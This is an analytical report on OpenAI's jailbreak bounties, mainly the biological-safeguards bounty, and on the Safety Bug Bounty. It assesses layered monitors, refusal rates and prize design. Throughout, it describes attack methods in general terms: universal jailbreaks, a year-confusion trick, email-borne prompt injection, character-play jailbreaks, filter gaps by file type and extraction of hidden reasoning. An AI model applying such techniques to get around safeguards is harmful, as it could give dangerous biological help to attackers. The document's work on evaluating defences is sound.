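Separate checks make step 4 easier because OpenAI can change the monitor without retraining the agent. Adding the jailbreak to the safety tests also lets OpenAI notice if a later change makes it work again.

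The bounty supplies reports for step 1 and can bring in jailbreaks that the other two sources, social media and ordinary traffic, would miss. Social media reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to publish, and a jailbreak that fools the monitor is hard to find in ordinary traffic because the monitor doesn't flag it. These gaps are a large part of the argument for paying for jailbreak reports.

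OpenAI relied on this when it decided the remaining risk was acceptable. It gave three main reasons: universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for dangerous content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to discover and fix public jailbreaks through the bounty and the protocol. The third depends on speed, but the system card gives no deadline for a fix. Teran also asked how quickly OpenAI could detect someone exploiting the system and step in.

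### How the layers changed

By the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI had added activation classifiers, which monitor the patterns of numbers inside the model as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI used these classifiers for higher-risk cases on Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

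On those models, a similar classifier worked alongside the older topical one, and either could send a conversation to the reasoning monitor. This probably makes it harder to avoid both checks with one trick, since an attacker who disguises their words may not be able to disguise what happens inside the model. OpenAI also kept the model's safety training separate from the training of its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", evidently because safeguards that fail together protect much less than one would expect from their separate scores.

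The model's own refusals didn't improve with every release. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, but Sol refused only about 1% of the harmless prompts in the test, down from 8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe prompts and refused about 2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting that the company can turn on for users it considers high-risk.

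OpenAI can also loosen the refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life-science research, uses the same weights (the numerical values set in training) as Astra but answers more dual-use questions. In a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI offers it only to organizations it has approved, so vetting customers partly replaces the refusals that other users face.

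The refusals weakened again with the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In a passage of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused the requests in one test when the biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the outer layers apparently made up for the weak refusals.

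## Why OpenAI began to pay for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly explained why it started paying for some jailbreaks two years after ruling them all out. When it announced the agent round in July 2025, the only reason it gave was that the bounty was part of its "ongoing efforts to strengthen our safeguards" in biology. It used the same phrase for the GPT-5 round and the standing program, and didn't mention the 2023 exclusion in any of the three announcements.

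OpenAI came closest to an explanation in March 2026, when it launched the Safety Bug Bounty. It wrote that jailbreaks were out of scope for that program, but that it periodically ran private campaigns on "certain harm types", such as biological risk. It didn't say why it treated biology differently.

OpenAI's other documents show fairly clearly why it wanted the bounty. We can only infer that it set aside its old objections for the same reason, but the inference is strong.

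### What changed in the first half of 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI still kept its bug bounties separate from its jailbreak testing. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's progress report for an AI summit in Paris, listed its public bug bounties under cybersecurity. The company had tested its models' resistance to jailbreaks on public "jailbreak arenas", where outsiders try to jailbreak the models.

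At the time, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after applying its safety measures, and could release the model only if the score after was medium or lower. Under the version of its *Preparedness Framework* that replaced this rule in April 2025, OpenAI can release a High capability model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

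OpenAI also changed how it tests the safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. It doesn't explain the flaw, but one problem is that a model that refuses every question gets a low score, which doesn't show how the model would respond to the same questions with a jailbreak.

OpenAI therefore needed evidence about jailbreaks in particular. The framework's examples include the results of red teaming, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, the time it takes to patch a new one, and "results from public jailbreak bounties". OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, so it wasn't obliged to run a bounty. But three months before the agent round, it had named jailbreak bounties as evidence that could help justify a release.

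The need became more urgent in June, when OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability, and that it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company needed "near perfection" in detecting and preventing harmful use, and that even "one in 100,000" wouldn't be good enough.

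None of OpenAI's safeguards came close to this standard on its own. The reasoning monitor it released with ChatGPT agent a month later missed about 16% of the dangerous cases in its hardest test. Heidecke said that human reviewers would have to catch what the filters missed before it caused harm. But OpenAI still needed near perfection and didn't have it, so it had a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses after a release.

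In its June statement, OpenAI described a problem that a bounty could help with, though it didn't mention a bounty. Most expert red teamers don't know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience breaking models. OpenAI was using both groups and pairing them for the most sophisticated tests.

A bounty with set questions partly makes up for the shortage of people skilled in both jailbreaking and biology. A skilled jailbreaker doesn't need to know which biological information is dangerous, because OpenAI has already chosen the questions and can have its own experts judge the answers. When it opened the agent round, OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and didn't require all three. The shortage is a plausible reason for the format, but OpenAI has never given it as one.

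### The bounty's part in the case for release

In the agent's system card, OpenAI cited the bounty as one reason for judging the risk of undiscovered universal jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized". The framework requires this before a High capability model can be released, so the bounty was part of the argument for releasing the agent. OpenAI said the goal was to test whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after deployment, so that the company could learn from it and respond quickly.

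But the bounty had produced no evidence when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, because participants couldn't start testing until July 29, 12 days later. The framework's example is the *results* of jailbreak bounties, and OpenAI could only expect results at that point.

Even after testing began, the bounty could protect the public only if participants found the same jailbreaks that an attacker would. UK AISI had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, so several could plausibly exist at once. Suppose that seven remained after the release, all equally easy to find, and a participant reported one. If OpenAI's patch blocked only that one, an attacker who had found one of the seven at random would still have a 6 in 7 chance (about 86%) that it worked.

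A patch that blocks a whole family of attacks would be much more effective. The bounty's value therefore depends heavily on how much OpenAI can fix from a single report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on this.

The result would also be hard to interpret if nobody won. A researcher who values her time at $100 an hour and thinks she has a 10% chance of winning $25,000 would expect to win $2,500 on average, enough to justify about 25 hours of work. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model keeps trying for weeks or months. Some participants would presumably work much longer than 25 hours out of curiosity or concern, but an unclaimed prize might just mean that the jailbreak was too much work for the money.

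OpenAI's framework includes a better measure for red teaming, success relative to the resources the red teamers used. To apply it to a bounty, OpenAI would have to record how many people took part and how long they spent. It would be quite reassuring if fifty experts failed after a month, but not if five gave up after a weekend.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI doesn't discuss what level of assurance its safety evidence must provide. The post makes this objection about models that misbehave on their own, but it applies to jailbreaks too. The framework requires OpenAI to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work but doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what bounty result, if any, would make OpenAI withdraw a model.

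The bounty hadn't started when OpenAI released the agent on July 17, so it could add only a little to the case for the release. That doesn't make the bounty a bad idea. It was one of several reasons for the release, and OpenAI had also done a lot of testing beforehand.

### How the bio bounty deals with the 2023 objections

In 2023, OpenAI objected that model safety issues weren't discrete bugs that could be fixed directly, and that addressing them often took "substantial research and a broader approach". The bio bounty deals well with the objection that the issues aren't discrete, but only partly with the objection that they can't be fixed directly.

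Because the questions are fixed, OpenAI can count jailbreaks. A participant has to use a single strategy to get through what OpenAI calls a "ladder" of questions. Someone who knows biology still has to grade the answers, but everyone gets the same questions, so OpenAI can prepare the grading in advance.

Only the first person to clear all the questions wins the top prize, so OpenAI also avoids most disputes about whether a second successful prompt exploits the same weakness as the first.

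But a winning prompt is less useful to an engineer than the kind of proof of concept Pogorelec describes, which isolates the bug. The prompt shows that the safeguards failed, but not why. If it is several paragraphs long, someone may have to remove or change parts of it one at a time to find out which of them matter.

Once OpenAI understands the failure, it can often address it without changing the model. For example, UK AISI's tests led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI fixed flaws in its product, classifiers and policy enforcement.

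This is much closer to ordinary bug fixing than OpenAI's 2023 explanation suggested. But a classifier trained on known attacks may still miss a new one, and some jailbreaks may require retraining the model. These problems still take substantial research, as OpenAI said in 2023, but by 2025 it had a remediation team to do that work and monitors that the team could change.

The bio bounty is also consistent with OpenAI's earlier request to report jailbreaks through a separate form. Participants use a dedicated platform, and their findings go to the remediation team, so OpenAI has kept jailbreaks out of the ordinary bounty and added payment to a separate channel.

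Vetting prevents a flood of reports. A public prize for biological jailbreaks would also encourage thousands of strangers to extract dangerous information from ChatGPT, and those who succeeded would then have that information. This problem didn't arise with rude answers and hardly arises with login bugs. OpenAI reduces the risk by choosing the participants and making them sign an NDA, but it also loses the help of talented people it doesn't know or doesn't trust.

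Most of the old objections still apply to ordinary jailbreaks. No list of ten questions can represent everything a model should refuse, from insults to malware. To patch jailbreaks on another subject in the same way, OpenAI would need a monitor for that subject too. Many reports would also concern answers that do little or no harm.

These objections are weaker for jailbreaks on other dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks, since OpenAI could write test questions for those too. Its statement that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" was too broad, because at least one kind fits reasonably well if the company designs the program around it.

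### A narrow exception

In 2023, OpenAI's bug bounty rules excluded "getting the model to tell you how to do bad things". OpenAI now asks participants in its bio bounties to do this, but only for biology. The rest of the rule remains in place, so a person who gets ChatGPT to swear or write a virus still can't claim a reward just for the jailbreak.

In 2023, OpenAI argued mainly that it couldn't fix jailbreaks directly. In the rules of the Safety Bug Bounty, however, it argues that many of them don't matter much. It excludes general bypasses of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The newer argument is more convincing, and it leaves room for paying when a jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe.

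Paying for biological jailbreaks also fits OpenAI's framework for deciding which dangers to track. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A pathogen that spreads from person to person is severe and can't be recalled, whereas an insulting answer isn't severe.

OpenAI probably started with biology because of the agent's test results. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the agent was about as good as o3 at hacking and no better than earlier models on tasks relevant to self-improvement. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability only in biology and chemistry, so these were the only areas where OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough.

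When OpenAI made the program permanent in July 2026, it extended the exception to future models but not to other subjects.

### Other explanations

OpenAI's documented purpose is to find and fix universal jailbreaks after a release. Other motives could have contributed, and the evidence for them varies.

Anthropic had already offered to pay for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. According to DIGIT, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025, the same as OpenAI's first top prize. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea or felt it should match a competitor, but this inference rests only on the timing and the similar design.

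Outside calls for safety bounties and better protection of researchers plausibly had some influence too, since OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor after reading the draft by Longpre and colleagues. If so, OpenAI adopted only a small part of what its critics had asked for. They wanted protection for independent research on any flaw, while OpenAI offered prizes on one subject to people it had selected and required confidentiality.

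OpenAI had also promised the US government that it would reward people for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems. Under the voluntary commitments in The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for such reports, including reports of unsafe behaviors. The bio bounty fits this description very well. However, the commitment is much easier to satisfy as it appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, which lets a company include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty instead. OpenAI's bounty already covered ChatGPT.

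OpenAI then waited two years. In the meantime, it wrote in answers published with the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it permitted and encouraged responsible red teaming through its existing bounty program. The 2023 promise is plausibly part of the background, but it doesn't explain why the change came in July 2025. There is no support for the idea that a law forced OpenAI to act, and OpenAI cited no law when it announced the bio bounties.

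Publicity is harder to assess as a motive. A $25,000 prize costs a company like OpenAI almost nothing and brings favorable attention. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* presented the larger prize as a sign of the growing importance of AI safety. Teran called OpenAI's approach to the agent "industry-leading" and included its programs for finding security holes among the main safeguards.

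The NDA could count for or against the idea that OpenAI wanted publicity. A company that mainly wanted attention might prefer a public contest with a named winner. But the NDA lets OpenAI take credit for the bounty while keeping embarrassing results private. Publicity is a plausible side benefit, but there is no direct evidence that it was the main reason.

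## The rules of the biosecurity challenges

OpenAI has published rules for three rounds of the bio bounty and for the standing program that followed them. The main terms are:

| Round | Model and product | Dates | Questions | Prizes | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent round | ChatGPT agent | Applications July 17 to 29, 2025; testing from July 29, no published end | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several prompts | NDA on prompts, completions, findings and communications |
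| GPT-5 round | GPT-5, product not specified | Applications August 25 to September 15, 2025; testing from September 16, no published end | 10, biology and chemistry | Same as the agent round | Same |
| GPT-5.5 round | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Applications April 23 to June 22, 2026; testing April 28 to July 27 | 5, biology | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 on July 9 | Same |
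| Standing program | GPT-5.6 at the start, product not specified | Announced July 9, 2026; rolling applications, no end date | Not published | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA, coverage not specified |

In every round, OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller awards for partial wins. In 2026 it dropped chemistry and the $10,000 prize, and it doesn't appear to have explained either change.

### From application to payment

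Applicants to the agent round had to send OpenAI their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis until July 29, the first day of testing, so anyone who applied at the last minute probably started late. OpenAI also invited people from a list of biological red-teamers it already trusted.

The GPT-5 round worked the same way, although OpenAI seems to have extended the deadline. LatestLY's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Programme* (2025) gives it as September 8, while the application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), gives September 15. OpenAI's announcement of the round is dated September 5, eleven days after applications opened, so OpenAI may have wanted to give latecomers more time.

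OpenAI admitted people to the GPT-5.5 round in cohorts and said it might accept unsuccessful applicants into a later cohort. The standing program takes applications continuously. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, but no longer mentions a plan. People who applied to the GPT-5.5 round don't have to reapply.

This is more convenient for researchers with a promising idea, who no longer have to wait for the next round, only for OpenAI to accept them. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI was telling researchers to apply to its private campaigns "when they arise", according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

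Before she starts, she signs the NDA. In the first three rounds it covered all prompts, completions (the model's replies), findings and communications, so she couldn't publish even a failed attempt. In the 2025 rounds, any collaborators had to sign it too. OpenAI then gives her access to its bio bounty platform. She must already have a ChatGPT account, which suggests that she attacks the ordinary product and uses the platform to receive questions and submit results. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't described the platform.

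She has to start from a clean chat, a new conversation with no earlier messages. This stops her from spending an hour persuading the model to cooperate and then presenting only the last prompt as the jailbreak. It also makes the result easier to reproduce, since OpenAI can paste the same text into a new chat.

If the prompt gets through all the questions, OpenAI judges the answers and decides the payment. In the first three rounds, only the first person to do this could claim the top prize. Any other award was at OpenAI's discretion, and the application page for the GPT-5.5 round listed the possible award as $0 to $25,000.

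### The moderation condition

In the agent round, a participant had to get all ten answers, and OpenAI didn't say what would happen if she triggered moderation. In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI added that she had to get them "without prompting moderation", and it kept this condition for the GPT-5.5 round. OpenAI didn't define the phrase, which most likely means that no automated check may block an answer or flag the conversation.

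The condition makes the prize harder to win and a winning jailbreak more worrying. A jailbreak that triggers a flag every time is much less useful to an attacker than one that triggers none, because it will probably get him banned before he finishes.

However, the condition excludes some jailbreaks that OpenAI should want to know about. If the flag comes only after the answer has appeared on the screen, the attacker already has the answer and can keep going with enough spare accounts. OpenAI could reward such a jailbreak as a partial win, but it hasn't promised to.

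A participant may not know whether she has met the condition. She would notice a blocked answer, but she might not see a flag that goes only to OpenAI's reviewers.

### What OpenAI hasn't explained

The biggest gap in the rules is how answers will be graded. OpenAI asks for a prompt that will "successfully answer" the questions, which could mean anything from getting past a refusal to producing instructions that an expert would accept as correct and complete. If the model writes a confident lab procedure that doesn't work, the participant would succeed under the looser standard but fail under the stricter one, even after defeating every safeguard.

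OpenAI also hasn't said how many attempts it allows or whether participants see the questions in advance. It isn't clear whether all the questions go into one chat or each gets a new one.

OpenAI has also not publicly promised to protect participants from account bans, which it switched off for UK AISI. Even UK AISI's late attacks set off many flags during development, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so a bounty participant would probably trigger many before finding a prompt that triggers none. If the moderation condition applied to the whole search rather than just the winning run, almost nobody could win.

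OpenAI presumably exempts participants from bans in some way, since it is inviting them to attack its model, but a researcher can't confirm this before she applies. If she uses the same ChatGPT account for her job, she might reasonably decide that a small chance of a prize isn't worth risking a ban.

OpenAI may well explain all of this to the people it accepts, but the NDA covers its communications with them, so they couldn't share the explanation.

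### Are newer models covered?

OpenAI said the standing program would cover its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward". GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, 2026, the end of the testing period OpenAI had originally announced. After that, a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 no longer qualified, even if people were still using the model.

Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra (in September) and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (in November). At the end of October, its public announcement still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI tells participants about changes in scope directly, so it could have added GPT-6 Astra without updating the announcement. OpenAI promised to cover future models, so it probably has added newer ones or will, but there doesn't seem to be any public confirmation.

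The GPT-6.2 models would be particularly useful targets. OpenAI rates both High in biology and chemistry, in a system card passage that thezvi quotes. A bounty would be one way to test whether OpenAI's late adjustment to their refusals was enough.

### How reliable does a prompt have to be?

Cutting the test from ten questions to five made it easier to pass by luck. In the earlier illustration, a prompt with an independent 90% chance of working on each question passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

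The undisclosed limit on attempts could affect the difficulty more than the cut from ten questions to five. Suppose a prompt works half the time on each question. With one try per question, a participant has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten answers. If she can try each question five times and keep the best answer, her chance rises to about 97% for each question and about 73% for all ten.

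Real successes are also unlikely to be independent, because every question uses the same jailbreak against the same model and filters. heise online describes an old jailbreak called Time Bandit, in which users confused ChatGPT about what year it was. If the model has the year wrong for one question, it will probably still have it wrong for the next question in the same chat.

In an extreme case, also invented, a prompt jailbreaks the model on every question in 90% of chats and on none in the other 10%. It still works on each question 90% of the time on average. But if all the questions go into one chat, it gets through all of them 90% of the time, whether there are five, ten or fifty, so adding questions doesn't make the test harder for this prompt.

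OpenAI called the 2025 test a "ten-level" challenge, which suggests that the questions got harder. If so, a prompt's chance of clearing all ten could depend mostly on the hardest question. A prompt that works 98% of the time on nine questions and 40% of the time on the last would clear all ten in about a third of runs, almost the same as a prompt that works 90% of the time on every question.

OpenAI uses roughly the opposite rule in one of its own jailbreak tests. For GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers held conversations with the model, adjusting their strategy as they went. They had up to *n* attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the model would pass a twenty-attempt test only about 36% of the time.

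So the attacker has to succeed consistently in the bounty, while the model has to resist consistently in the Astra test. The Astra test is more realistic for an attacker who needs one answer and can keep trying. The bounty is closer to the threat OpenAI worries about most in biology, which is someone who needs reliable help over a long period. Bounty participants also have to get past the production filters, which the Astra test leaves out.

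### What would a win prove?

A winning prompt would be strong evidence against OpenAI's safeguards, because one method would have gotten past both the model's training and the automated checks at once, at least for the model and product in that round. OpenAI's case for releasing these models rests partly on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, so the time the winner took would matter a lot.

A win shows that the model gave information it was supposed to withhold, but it would be much weaker evidence of real-world harm. The answers might contain mistakes, and someone would still need materials and practical skill to use them. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it compares the answers with what a person could find using a search engine. Without that comparison, a win doesn't show how much the information would help.

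A winning prompt might also not work outside the test. In the GPT-5.5 round, participants attacked the model only in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent, and a prompt that works there could fail in ChatGPT if the two use different checks. Participants who can see the questions could also adjust a prompt until it works on those five but few others.

OpenAI could test for this by keeping a few questions secret and trying the winning prompt on them. It already does something similar in its automated tests. When it tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra couldn't do well on those just by training on that attacker's prompts.

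In some respects a real attacker has an easier task than a participant. The attacker isn't limited to one prompt, may need only two of the five answers, and can combine what ChatGPT provides with textbooks or another company's model.

Even if nobody wins, one of the layers could still be broken. SecureBio found the weak refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra, within four days of getting access, because it could test a version without the outer classifiers. A bounty participant can test only the full system, so she would have seen only refusals on the same test and couldn't have told OpenAI about the weakness.

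### Is the prize large enough?

A participant could fairly complain about the pay. Suppose she expects to spend 80 hours on the challenge and thinks she has a 5% chance of winning. These figures are also only an illustration. Her expected hourly earnings are:

- at $25,000: 0.05 × $25,000 ÷ 80 ≈ $16
- at $50,000: 0.05 × $50,000 ÷ 80 ≈ $31

Even the larger figure is low for someone who could charge $100 an hour as a security consultant. To match that rate over 80 hours, she would need a 16% chance of winning $50,000, or a 32% chance of winning $25,000. In this example, she would usually earn nothing for her 80 hours, unless OpenAI chose to pay her for a partial win.

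An estimate of a 5% chance of winning isn't especially pessimistic. If twenty equally skilled people compete for one prize that somebody is certain to win, each has a 5% chance. If it's possible that nobody wins, each person's chance is lower.

The prize also looks small next to OpenAI's payments for software bugs. According to Pogorelec, in November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical bugs more than fourfold on average. With bonuses, the one-click account takeover can now earn slightly more than a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biological safeguards, though OpenAI probably doesn't consider the takeover more dangerous.

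When OpenAI raised its bounties in November, it promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days if the new rates were higher. When it doubled the bio prize in July, it applied the new amount to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which helped people still working on GPT-5.5 in the last 18 days of testing. But it didn't say whether it would top up earlier awards, if there were any.

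The best reply is that the prize doesn't have to pay for all the testing. OpenAI reports that three campaigns to test its biological safeguards had taken more than 5,000 hours by September 2025, in addition to the work of UK AISI and others. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $500,000, ten times the current prize. The bounty only has to attract a few people who might find what the other testers missed, and some of them will take part because they care about biosecurity or enjoy the puzzle.

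OpenAI also has a reason not to set the prize as high as possible. Participants are trying to obtain dangerous information, and a million-dollar prize would attract more people mainly interested in the money. OpenAI would have to vet them all and would probably make more mistakes.

These are good reasons for a moderate prize, but they don't show that $50,000 is the right amount. Bug hunters often accept uncertain pay partly because they can publish their findings later and build a reputation. The NDA takes most of that away, so OpenAI should probably pay more. It could also pay participants a modest fee for their time. Paying twenty people $50 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $80,000, and if nobody won, OpenAI would have a record of how hard they had tried.

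### Should only the first winner get the top prize?

Ordinary bug bounties also pay only the first person to report each fault, but in the first three bio rounds OpenAI offered one top prize for the whole challenge. If participants in the GPT-5.5 round had found seven different universal jailbreaks, as many as UK AISI found before the agent's release, only the fastest person would have been entitled to the top prize.

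This weakens the incentive to continue once somebody has won. Testing in the GPT-5.5 round lasted about three months. If someone had submitted the first universal jailbreak in the first week, everyone else would have spent the remaining time working for awards of unknown size. The cohorts also made the race uneven, because someone in the first group could start up to eight weeks before someone who applied on the last day.

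A single prize can also delay reports. A participant whose prompt gets the model to answer four of the five questions might win the full prize if she keeps working. If she reports the prompt now, she gets whatever OpenAI decides to give her, and OpenAI may patch the weakness she was relying on. She therefore has a good reason to wait, and the weakness stays open in the meantime.

OpenAI clearly thinks a weakness can deserve attention even if exploiting it doesn't always work. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack that could take control of the computer ChatGPT agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A jailbreak that worked half the time on each question would almost never succeed on ten in a row, but OpenAI should still want to hear about it quickly.

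The single prize does give participants a reason to hurry, since a participant with four answers knows that somebody else could submit all five tomorrow. It also spares OpenAI from deciding whether a second winning prompt is new or just a rewording of the first, and it keeps the cost predictable.

The cost argument is weak for a company of OpenAI's size, since seven $50,000 prizes would total $350,000. The argument about rewording is better, but OpenAI could patch the first jailbreak and then pay for the next one that beats the patch. Publishing an amount for each question cleared would also give people less reason to hold back partial results.

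OpenAI may already have moved in this direction. In its standing program, it offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer says that only the first one counts. It may now pay for each new jailbreak, or it may have left out the condition when it shortened the rules. A permanent program with only one prize would make little sense, so some form of repeat payment seems more likely.

### Who gets to take part?

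OpenAI chooses the people who test its safeguards, and it hasn't published its criteria or the number of people it accepts. It could favor researchers it already gets along with, and outsiders couldn't tell. Even if it chooses fairly, vetting by reputation misses people without one, and some of the best jailbreakers are probably hobbyists with no affiliation or published work.

The 2026 application may have made this worse. In 2025, an unknown applicant could show in the 150-word plan that she had a good idea. OpenAI's current description of the form mentions only name, affiliation and experience, so a hobbyist has less to offer, though she can still describe jailbreaks she has found elsewhere.

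Still, the case for some vetting is very strong, because a participant who succeeds obtains dangerous information. The NDA forbids participants to share it, but that won't stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI could make the selection more open without letting everybody in. Independent vetting, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, would at least stop OpenAI from choosing its own examiners. OpenAI could also publish how many people applied and how many it accepted, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

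Another option is a public qualifying round, open to anyone, with harmless questions that OpenAI has set its filters to block for the round. OpenAI's staff could then try the best prompts on the real questions. The prompts might not work as well there, but if one did work, someone OpenAI had never vetted would have a working jailbreak. OpenAI would have to patch it quickly, though the entrant wouldn't have received any dangerous biological information in the contest itself.

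## Where a jailbreak report goes now

OpenAI now runs three bounty programs, but someone who jailbreaks one of its models usually can't count on payment from any of them. The Security Bug Bounty covers software vulnerabilities, and the bio bounty covers universal biological jailbreaks found by people OpenAI has selected. The Safety Bug Bounty of March 25, 2026 covers a list of AI-specific problems, most of which involve agents.

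### What the Safety Bug Bounty accepts

The first item on OpenAI's list is prompt injection. Suppose a user asks her agent to summarize her inbox, and one email contains an attacker's instructions to forward him her bank statement. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the statement without breaking into anything, because the user has already given the agent permission to read and send her mail.

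OpenAI accepts such attacks if they work at least 50% of the time, but doesn't say how many attempts its reviewers make. The number matters for attacks near the threshold. If a reviewer makes ten attempts with an injection that works half the time, she has only about a 62% chance of seeing five or more successes. An injection that works 30% of the time would pass the same check about 15% of the time.

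The program also covers:

- agents that perform a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale
- other harmful actions by agents, if the harm is plausible and material
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning
- ways around account controls, such as checks against automated use, suspensions and bans

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex among the covered products. The program also covers connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. Researchers who test connections made through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links) must also follow the outside service's terms.

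In two of these categories, OpenAI comes close to paying for jailbreaks. For example, a prompt that tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning works much like a jailbreak, but OpenAI accepts reports of it, presumably because competitors could learn from the leaked material.

Bans are also the last layer of OpenAI's biological safeguards. An outsider who finds a way around a ban can therefore submit it to a public bounty, but one who gets the model to answer dangerous biology questions has no clear claim to a reward.

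### Payments and rerouting

The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. To earn the maximum, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear fixes. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

The first payments were much smaller. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn found two rewards in the first few days, averaging $500. The Security Bug Bounty had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, so typical rewards were fairly similar even though the maximums were far apart. That has probably changed, because OpenAI raised its Security rewards in November and doesn't appear to have raised the Safety ones.

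A researcher who picks the wrong public program may still earn a reward. OpenAI's Safety and Security teams triage submissions to the Safety Bug Bounty and can move a report between the two public programs "depending on scope and ownership". OpenAI doesn't mention moving reports into the bio bounty.

### The case-by-case clause

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty and refers researchers to its private campaigns. But it may pay for a flaw the program doesn't list if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

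As in 2023, OpenAI wants to pay for problems it can fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that the newer program exists "to reward for bug fixes" and can't reward requests for general improvements.

In 2023 OpenAI excluded all jailbreaks, but the new clause lets it judge each flaw separately. OpenAI has also added a condition about harm.

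Suppose ChatGPT answers forbidden questions when they arrive in a certain type of file, because its filter doesn't scan those files. This flaw could pass OpenAI's test, since an engineer can fix it by making the filter scan those files. A jailbreak that talks the model into playing a character who will answer anything probably couldn't pass, because OpenAI may have to retrain the model to fix it, and the next character might still work.

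However, an outsider can struggle to tell the two apart, because she sees only her prompt and the model's answer. Unlike UK AISI, she can't read the monitor's written reasoning, so she may not be able to recommend the right fix even if it is simple.

It's also unclear whether the clause can apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI says without qualification that jailbreaks are out of scope, but it separately excludes bypasses with no demonstrable impact, which suggests that a bypass with a serious impact might qualify.

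The phrase "user harm" is also a problem because, read literally, it might exclude biological jailbreaks, which mainly endanger people other than the user. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since ITPro describes the program's general requirement as "material harm", without limiting it to users.

### Six sample reports

The six reports below are invented. The feedback form in the first two rows comes from OpenAI's older Bugcrowd rules, and OpenAI may have replaced it since.

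| Report | Where it goes | Rule that decides | Is the answer clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes ChatGPT insult the user | Feedback form, unpaid | OpenAI excludes rude output from both public programs | Yes |
| A prompt gets one harmful answer | Feedback form, or possibly the Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may consider fixable flaws case by case | No |
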